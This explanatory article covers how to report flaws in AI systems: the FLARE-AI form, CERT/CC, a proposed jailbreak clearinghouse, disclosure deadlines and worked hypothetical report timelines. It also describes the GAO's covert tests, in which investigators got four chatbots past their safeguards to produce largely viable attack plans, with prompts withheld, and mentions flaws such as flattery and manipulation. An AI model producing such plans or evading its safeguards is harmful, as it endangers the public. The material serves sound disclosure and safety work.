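Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, and nine have a route to publication. The shortest form, for OpenAI's security bounty, has seven fields. The longest has 53 and belongs to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on sexual images of children.

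Eight of the systems have some process for sharing reports with other organizations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

The survey also shows that someone who wants to report the "car accident" picture has few options. CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, the US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts security incidents, and MITRE accepts incidents of all kinds. Several public databases accept hazards but have no process for passing them on. By the survey's classification, only one public form accepts hazards in any company's system and also shares reports. It belongs to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI, which may have little interest in a picture that appeared without any attack.

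The researchers last checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak program. Those programs give people more ways to report, but neither creates a shared system.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies. The rest came mainly from incident databases, safety groups, bounty platforms and policy organizations. Red-teamers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

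Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The team compromised by requiring six fields and showing optional ones only when relevant, up to a total of 30. In response to the experts' comments, the team also added an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model and changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had broken the rules.

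All seven companies in the developer group train their own models. Small companies that only build on other companies' models had little or no say in the design, though they may have the most trouble working out where to send a report.

### One report, from the form to the recipients

Suppose a user of an image app enters "car accident" 200 times and gets a sexualized picture six times. She could report it through FLARE-AI as follows:

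1. She answers three yes-or-no questions, about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question would stop the normal process and direct her to the proper authorities. Her answers are all no, so the form treats her report as a hazard. If she thought the picture had already harmed someone, she would file it as an incident.
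2. She identifies the app and, if she can, the model. She may leave out her contact details, but then nobody can ask her questions.
3. She chooses the types of harm and rates their severity separately for individuals and for society. The team separated these ratings after researchers pointed out that a problem can be minor for one person but serious when it affects many.
4. She describes what happened, including the six bad pictures in 200 attempts. She can add a session identifier to help the company find its logs, and say whether she has published the finding or plans to. Recipients told the team that this helps them decide what to handle first, but in the survey only CERT/CC and Google asked for it.
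5. She downloads the report and chooses who should receive it from a list of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. The form selects some of them in advance, based on her answers.

The six required items are a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name, since the form allows anonymous reports.

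The downloaded report is in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, also records how the pieces are related, for example by linking a model to its developer. FLARE-AI can convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and other organizations use, so the reporter doesn't have to enter the same details again.

But the fifth step depends heavily on the second. FLARE-AI adds the model's developer to the list if the user names the model, but a user who knows only the app's name may have to find the developer herself. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws in AI supply chains to future work, including those that spread when one company's product relies on another's API. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't yet fully solve the problem that Jones's case illustrates. Until it does, the best approach is for users to select both the product company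 and the developer whenever they can identify them.

She will also struggle to decide which of the developer's rivals to tell, since she has tested only one app. She could send them a short warning and let them run the same request on their own models, rather than claim that all those models have the flaw.

### What FLARE-AI could deliver in 2026

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a demo of the reporting form on July 1. Only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the form produced a list of suitable recipients and a file that the reporter could download and send. This could still save time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling out separate forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

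On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that FLARE-AI sent vulnerability reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. This isn't necessarily a change, because CERT/CC may already have been one of the few recipients in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the tool as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part, and named no developer that had accepted a report through it.

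The evidence for FLARE-AI is also preliminary. The red-teamers' trials helped the team fix confusing wording and add missing options, but the team has not yet measured whether people report more flaws, whether companies handle reports faster, or whether coordination improves.

Evidence from ordinary security suggests that better delivery may not be enough. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) describes how researchers assessed 129 organizations and, in March 2026, sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, organizations had fixed about half of the most serious problems, at the same rate whether or not they had received a report. The researchers tested only a single email in one industry, so the result doesn't rule out reminders or a publication deadline working better. But it is a good reason to judge FLARE-AI by how many flaws companies fix,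 not how many reports it delivers. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* similarly treats disclosure as a process that should end with people installing the fix.

Some reports never reach anyone who can act on them. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes researchers' attempts to report privacy weaknesses in links sent by text message. They got no response about 132 web domains. One service's published encryption key for reports had expired almost three years earlier. At another company, the researchers spent about 15 minutes on the phone with a representative and then a manager, who promised to follow up but never did. A shared form could help keep contact details current, but it could not make companies follow up.

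Vendors don't have to cooperate with CERT/CC either, but CERT/CC can publish without them. FLARE-AI asks about the reporter's publication plans but doesn't set a publication date. A reporter who wants a deadline has to get a coordinator to take the case or set the deadline herself. If she is reporting a harmful picture and CERT/CC doesn't consider it a vulnerability, she has to set the deadline herself.

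### The risk of collecting unfixed flaws

A collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for hackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI so that it doesn't store reports centrally by default. But they also describe ways for recipients to search past reports and download them in bulk, which would require someone to store the reports. Who stores them and what they keep would matter a great deal.

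Even without a central collection, every recipient has a copy that could leak, so the risk rises with each recipient. If each of 12 recipients independently had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). This hardly matters for the car-accident picture. But for a universal jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon, the reporter should send the full prompt only to companies that need it for a fix, and give everyone else a general description. The paper proposes a similar division, with only public information going to incident databases and the technical details going to developers.

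### Who receives, grades and publishes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a neutral clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks from outsiders year-round, after checking their identities. It would grade each jailbreak by a standard rubric and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make a fix. The clearinghouse would then help the reporter publish and would pay them a bounty funded by the participating companies. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

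| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Who grades it | Who can publish | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC, then affected vendors | CERT/CC decides whether to take the case | CERT/CC, normally after 45 days | In operation |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the reporter chooses | Each recipient | The reporter, or a public database that receives the report | Demo with limited delivery |
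| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, then affected developers and government bodies | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | The reporter after the embargo; the clearinghouse publishes statistics | Proposal |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Unclear | Unclear | In operation; extent of use not public |
| Public incident databases | The database's staff | Staff may classify it | The database | In operation |

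The clearinghouse's main advantage over FLARE-AI is that somebody would be responsible for the case after the report went out. The company whose model failed would also no longer grade the report. But the same companies would help write the rubric and pay the bounties, so the clearinghouse's rules would need to prevent them from lowering a grade or withdrawing money after an embarrassing finding. Checking reporters' identities could keep dangerous material away from impostors but would discourage people who want to stay anonymous.

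The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rival companies may be reluctant to share their failures, but these have at least agreed to do so in principle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they share. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement regularly gets jailbreaks to every affected member or is mostly unused. An outsider also has to rely on a member to pass on her finding. Even if members shared a lot, she wouldn't know whether they had shared hers, and developers outside the forum wouldn't be warned.

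Companies' fear of lawsuits could be another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited companies' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that this affected how it handled reports. A clearinghouse would hold a dated record of what it had told each company, which could make companies more nervous about joining but would also make it riskier for those that joined to ignore a report. Legal protection for companies that promptly investigate and fix a flaw might persuade more to join, provided it didn't also protect companies that do nothing.

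Public incident databases avoid some of these problems because they can publish without a developer's permission. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that have appeared in the news. Its entries are useful for finding patterns and showing that a problem has happened before, but they are a poor way to warn companies about a dangerous jailbreak, because the information is already public by the time it reaches the database. A developer may also never read an entry about its model.

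Product companies could still be left out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about warning the "affected labs", but the companies that build on those labs' models need a warning too. Longpre and colleagues also worry that smaller companies will find it harder to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. A coordinator could ask the developer and any cloud host to send their customers a short warning. It would describe the harmful output and suggest a temporary block, but omit any jailbreak prompt because the prompt could leak.

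## What to do when a warning is ignored

Coordinators and shared forms can help get a report to the right companies, but they can't make anyone act on it. If a report seems to have been ignored, the reporter should first find out how the company has responded, because a reminder may help if the company hasn't replied but does little once it has closed the case.

### Reading the company's response

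Silence is the hardest response to interpret. The report may be in an unread mailbox or stuck behind a pile of worthless reports, or someone may have read it and decided to do nothing. Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once after receiving a flood of AI-generated claims. The limit initially stopped the security firm Bynario from submitting five real flaws. At curl, a widely used open-source data transfer tool, the share of bounty reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to below 5%. One short reminder, preferably through a second channel, is therefore fairer than assuming bad faith. An automated reply, like the one from xAI's safety mailbox in 2025, shows only that the message arrived, so the reporter should treat it as silence.

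A company that closes a report as out of scope has decided that it came through the wrong channel, and may not have checked whether the finding is true. The reporter should ask which team accepts such reports, then rewrite the report to fit that team's rules. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI's safety bounty requires an issue to be consistently reproducible and to have a clear set of steps for fixing it. A harmful picture that appears in 3% of attempts would fail the first requirement. Reporting the true rate through OpenAI's form for model behavior is better than exaggerating it and having the bounty's staff close the report because they can't reproduce the issue.

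When one company refers a reporter to another, the reporter should write to the second company but also ask the first to keep its case open and consider a temporary safeguard. Otherwise nobody at the first company has to check whether the second answered, as happened with Jones's first report.

If the company accepts the finding but calls it minor, more evidence will usually help more than stronger language. The reporter can run more attempts, have a second tester reproduce the result, and explain who could be hurt. The reporter can also ask what result would change the company's mind, which gives both sides something to test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers grade jailbreaks so inconsistently that one company's most severe finding might barely interest another. It is therefore still worth telling the product company about a finding that the developer graded low.

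When a company promises a fix and doesn't deliver it, the reporter is in a better position than in the other cases, because the company has at least admitted the problem. The reporter should retest first, in case the company fixed the flaw without telling anyone. If the flaw is still there, the company should explain the delay, give a new date and say what protects users until then. One extension is reasonable if the company can show that it's working on the fix. If the company misses the second date without an explanation, the reporter should stop waiting.

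### When to publish sooner

How long to wait also depends on the type of flaw. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026).

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious actors could use to cause concrete harm in the near future, and that has a specific, feasible fix. The category includes ordinary security holes and a small minority of weaknesses in AI safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. For publicly available systems, Transluce then publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

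Behavioral flaws include most of the problems that Transluce studies, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and inappropriate responses. The car-accident pictures would fit this category. Transluce sets no standard waiting period for these flaws and decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during a waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

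An embargo should protect people while a company prepares a fix, but attackers have little use for a flaw like the car-accident pictures. The developer may need months to retrain the model, and meanwhile a parent choosing an app for a child would benefit from knowing about the problem.

Some behavioral flaws are still unsafe to publish in full. Transluce's category also includes the sexual grooming of minors, where a detailed example could help an abuser. The policy allows Transluce to withhold details of any flaw if publishing them would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the system.

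Even for a harmless request, some notice is usually worthwhile, because the product company may be able to block the output within days and either company may spot a mistake in the test. Two weeks should normally be enough for both, though that number is a judgment and doesn't come from Transluce.

Transluce may give no notice to a developer that has retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives developers a reason to adopt such a policy. An individual reporter should be slower to withhold notice, because many small companies have no disclosure policy, and the missing warning would harm their users.

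Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce itself chose the 60-day limit and the separate treatment of behavioral flaws. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) identifies Conrad Stosz as both Transluce's head of governance and the forum's chair, so agreement between the two organizations is weak evidence that the wider field shares these views.

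### The reporter's steps

The table lists the reporter's steps in order and separates those with a published basis from those based on judgment. Most of the published rules were meant for software vulnerabilities, so applying them to harmful outputs also requires judgment.

| Step | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the product, version, date, request and number of attempts | During testing | Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version and means of access; counting attempts is judgment |
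| Report to both companies and tell each about the other | Day 0 | CERT/CC advises finders to keep asking who else to tell |
| Set a publication date | In the first message | CERT/CC uses 45 days; Transluce allows up to 60 for security vulnerabilities |
| Send a reminder, then stop waiting for a first reply | Days 7 and 14 | RCE Security publishes after 14 days of silence; the reminder is judgment |
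| Retest on the current version | Before each later step | Judgment |
| Ask a coordinator for help | After 14 days of silence, or when the companies disagree | CERT/CC accepts reports about unresponsive vendors; the timing is judgment |
| Complain to a regulator | When a company may have broken the law | Complaint procedures exist in law; the timing is judgment |
| Publish the harm without the method | On the date set | CERT/CC withholds exploits; Transluce withholds dangerous details |

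If the app doesn't show a model version, the reporter should write down the exact time of each attempt so that the product company can look up the version. The number of attempts also matters when retesting after an update, because a few clean results are poor evidence that the company has fixed a rare flaw.

Before running hundreds of attempts, the reporter should check whose safe harbor applies. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) explains that companies adopting HackerOne's standard safe harbor grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. But the protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a product company's promise may not cover tests of the underlying model, which belongs to someone else.

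Telling each company about the other makes it harder for either to assume that the other is handling the problem. In the first message, the reporter should also give both companies permission to share the report, or state which parts they may share. The reporter should include the publication date too, because a date first mentioned after an argument looks like a threat. The reporter should never offer to stay silent in exchange for money, because that could look like extortion.

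According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA's disclosure program mainly uses a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, so filing the same flaw with both probably adds little. If CERT/CC declines the case, the reporter should keep to the original publication date. Complaining to a regulator is worthwhile if the law might apply, but it shouldn't delay publication.

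The published account should describe the harm, the product, the dates, the number of attempts and the companies' answers. Sending the companies a draft a few days earlier lets them correct mistakes. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, shares its reports with developers before publication. Developers can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavorable results. An individual reporter can offer the same terms.

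The wait should be shorter if the flaw is already hurting people. CERT/CC shortens its wait for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and the same reasoning applies when an app is producing fake explicit pictures of real people. The reporter could give the product company a day or two to block the output and then warn the public. The warning could name the app and the danger but leave out the prompts that produce the pictures.

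If the method would help attackers, the reporter should withhold it even after the deadline passes. The reporter can still justifiably tell the public that the company has left a dangerous jailbreak unfixed for 60 days.

Sexual images of children need a different procedure from the start. The reporter should stop testing immediately, keep no copy as proof and, in the US, contact the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The reporter can instead write down the product, account and time, which can help investigators find the exchange. The reporter should not retest to check whether the company has fixed the problem.

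### What the company owes the reporter

Published standards are less specific about what a company should do with a report of a harmful output. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* describes ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard under which companies should coordinate disclosure, follow through on it and keep logs that support investigations. HackerOne sells disclosure services, so it benefits from a strict reading of the standard. The standard is also limited to security. The more detailed duties below are judgments, based mainly on how earlier reports went wrong.

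Each report needs one named owner who is responsible for it until the company closes the case. At a small company, this could be the founder. Without an owner, a report can pass through several teams that each do their job correctly while nobody checks the result.

The company should acknowledge the report within a few working days and give the reporter a case number and a date for the next update. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge security reports within three business days is a reasonable model for reports of harmful outputs. The first reply only has to show that a person has read the report, and a verdict can come later.

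If another company may have caused the flaw, the owner should forward the report to that company with the reporter's consent. The product company should also decide within days whether to add a temporary safeguard. If it decides against one, perhaps because the only available filter would block too many harmless pictures, it should tell the reporter why.

A company that closes a case should give its reasons in writing. The reporter can check a reason such as "we tried the request 300 times on the current version and saw no harmful pictures" or "we reproduced this but consider it acceptable". "Out of scope" alone is much less useful, since it could mean that the company doubts the finding, accepts the behavior or has no team for such reports.

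The reporter should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. For a serious dispute, the company could ask an outside expert, who needs to be independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the AEF-1 checklist for asking only whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. He points out that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A company choosing someone to hear appeals could use the same period and also ask about any job discussions.

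The company shouldn't pressure the reporter to stay silent. It can ask for more time and explain the danger of publishing, but it shouldn't threaten a lawsuit, close the person's account or demand that an employee delete a public letter, as Jones says happened to him. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for similar protections for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks companies to limit non-disclosure agreements, protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and allow redactions only for a set period and for reasons such as security and privacy. A reporter who has signed no agreement has at least as strong a claim to these protections. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for stronger protections for independent researchers,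 but companies don't have to follow either proposal.

### The researchers who went to The New York Times

Two cases from 2026 show that even reporting an ordinary security flaw can go badly. Independent researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their findings.

In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. They said it could have given them full access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

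The second report came from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks. In September its researchers found a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official bounty program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the bug. It paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for such a severe flaw.

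OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security reports seriously and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers brought to it, but he acknowledged "a need to move faster". His claim of immediate action is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account, unless OpenAI counts from when the right engineers received the report. Hacktron's complaint has stronger evidence because reporters saw copies of the Slack messages, while the evidence for the delay in the Objective-See case is Wardle's word. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

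"Disregarded" describes the Objective-See case better than the Hacktron case, in which OpenAI replied but objected to the researchers' testing methods. A company may have a fair complaint about someone's methods, but it should fix the flaw first and handle the complaint separately.

Both cases involved security flaws, not harmful outputs. Companies almost always say they accept reports of security flaws, so unclear rules about AI behavior don't explain what happened. Wardle got results through personal contacts, which most outside reporters don't have. An appeal route would give them another way to reach someone with authority.

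### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a more alarming finding without telling readers how to repeat it. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the companies did not know about the tests.

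Investigators gave two chatbots a scenario involving a bomb and two a scenario involving the electrical grid. MeriTalk (2026) reported that safeguards in all four responded, for example by refusing requests, but that investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though it found mistakes in them, such as an inaccurate map, and did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that many of the details were already online, but that the chatbots cut weeks or months of planning to hours.

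GAO withheld its prompts and methods for getting past the safeguards, and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs its IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). The published version still gave Congress enough information to judge the danger, including the type of attack, how long each test took and how GAO had checked the results with experts.

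Leaving out the chatbots' names made the findings less useful to people choosing between them. But GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own trials were too few to compare the products, so a ranking would have been misleading.

The report included written responses from all four companies. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked GAO for any further details the agency could share, so that Anthropic could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable, because the developer of an affected model usually needs the dangerous method to make a fix, even if it is sensible to keep that method from the public.

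GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, about five months or more after the tests. An ordinary person reporting a harmful output could publish the same way, describing the harm, withholding the method and attaching the companies' answers. Getting those answers would be harder without GAO's standing, since few companies would ignore a letter from an investigator for Congress.

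### "You tested an older model"

OpenAI's main public answer was that GAO's tests "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT." A spokesperson said this in a statement to ABC News, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), and added that the company had made considerable safety improvements since. Google likewise said that GAO had tested earlier models.

The answer is accurate and relevant to how dangerous the current products are, but it doesn't contradict the finding. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that GAO used the consumer models available that spring, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series, so the public was using those models when they failed.

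Companies can tell almost anyone who waits before publishing that an update has made the finding out of date. A new version may well come out during a 90-day embargo. If an update were enough to dismiss a finding, reporters who gave companies time would be worse off than those who published at once.

OpenAI offered some evidence of improvement. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the company reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. FedScoop adds that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that the new model refused the requests behind them. GAO's report contained no independent check of these results.

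Rerunning old requests is a good test for a flaw like the car-accident pictures, because an ordinary user types the request and stops. It is a weaker test of deliberate misuse, because GAO's investigators kept going after refusals, and someone attacking GPT-6 Astra would also adapt each request to the last answer. A more convincing test would give an independent tester the same amount of time to start again on the new model.

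Other companies' apps may still run on the old model, so a fix in ChatGPT may not protect their users. A developer that says a new model solves the problem should also say which older versions remain available, whether they have the flaw and when it will withdraw them. A reporter who is told that a new model solves the problem should retest the current version, publish the results for both versions and ask the product company which one it uses.

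### One report over 90 days

A report can recover from a bad start, as in this hypothetical case. A woman tests an image app that a small company built on another company's model. She enters "nurse on a night shift" 200 times, and eight of the pictures (4%) show an adult nurse in underwear.

| Day | Reporter | Product company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports to both companies, lets them share the report and sets publication for day 45 | | |
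| 2 | | Names an owner and sends a case number | Sends an automated reply |
| 4 | | Gets 13 bad pictures in 400 attempts, adds a stricter image filter and forwards the report with its logs and instructions | |
| 7 | Sends the developer a reminder | Contacts its account manager at the developer | |
| 9 | | Keeps its case open | Closes the report as outside its security program, gives its reasons and explains how to appeal |
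| 11 | Appeals | | |
| 16 | | | Reopens the case and names an owner on the team responsible for model behavior |
| 24 | | Learns of the developer's result and rewrites its instructions | Gets five bad pictures in 500 attempts without the app's instructions |
| 30 | | | Warns its other customers and suggests a temporary filter |
| 45 | Gets one bad picture in 200 attempts and moves publication to day 90 | Confirms that the filter will stay in place | Shows early results from a new version and asks for more time |
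| 78 | | Tests the new version and switches to it | Releases the new version and gives a date for withdrawing the old one |
| 85 | Gets no bad pictures in 300 attempts and sends both companies a draft | Corrects a date | Supplies a statement |
| 90 | Publishes | Closes the case in writing | Closes the case in writing |

The 45-day date comes from CERT/CC's vulnerability policy, and the other dates are judgment calls. A larger company could move faster at several points, especially between days 9 and 16.

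The developer's decision on day 9 was wrong, but the reporter could see from its written reasons how to challenge it. The product company had already changed its app to protect users by then, so the mistake delayed only the model's repair.

By day 24 the companies could compare their tests. The app produced bad pictures in about 3.3% of attempts, and the model alone in 1%. The product company found that its instructions asked for "glamorous" people in every scene, which probably explained much of the difference. If the company had just referred the reporter to the developer, it might have kept those instructions.

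The reporter had good reason to grant the extension on day 45. The app had almost certainly improved, because if the rate had still been 4%, she would have had only about a 0.3% chance of seeing at most one bad picture in 200 attempts. The developer had also shown her its progress.

Her result on day 85 is also encouraging, but seeing no bad pictures in 300 attempts is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. She therefore writes that she saw none in 300 attempts and does not claim that the companies have eliminated the problem. She includes the original request in her article because it is an ordinary phrase that gives an attacker no useful method.

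If the developer had ignored the report, the reminder and the appeal, she would have published on day 45. The product company's filter would already have been protecting the app's users, and her article would have warned people using the same model elsewhere.
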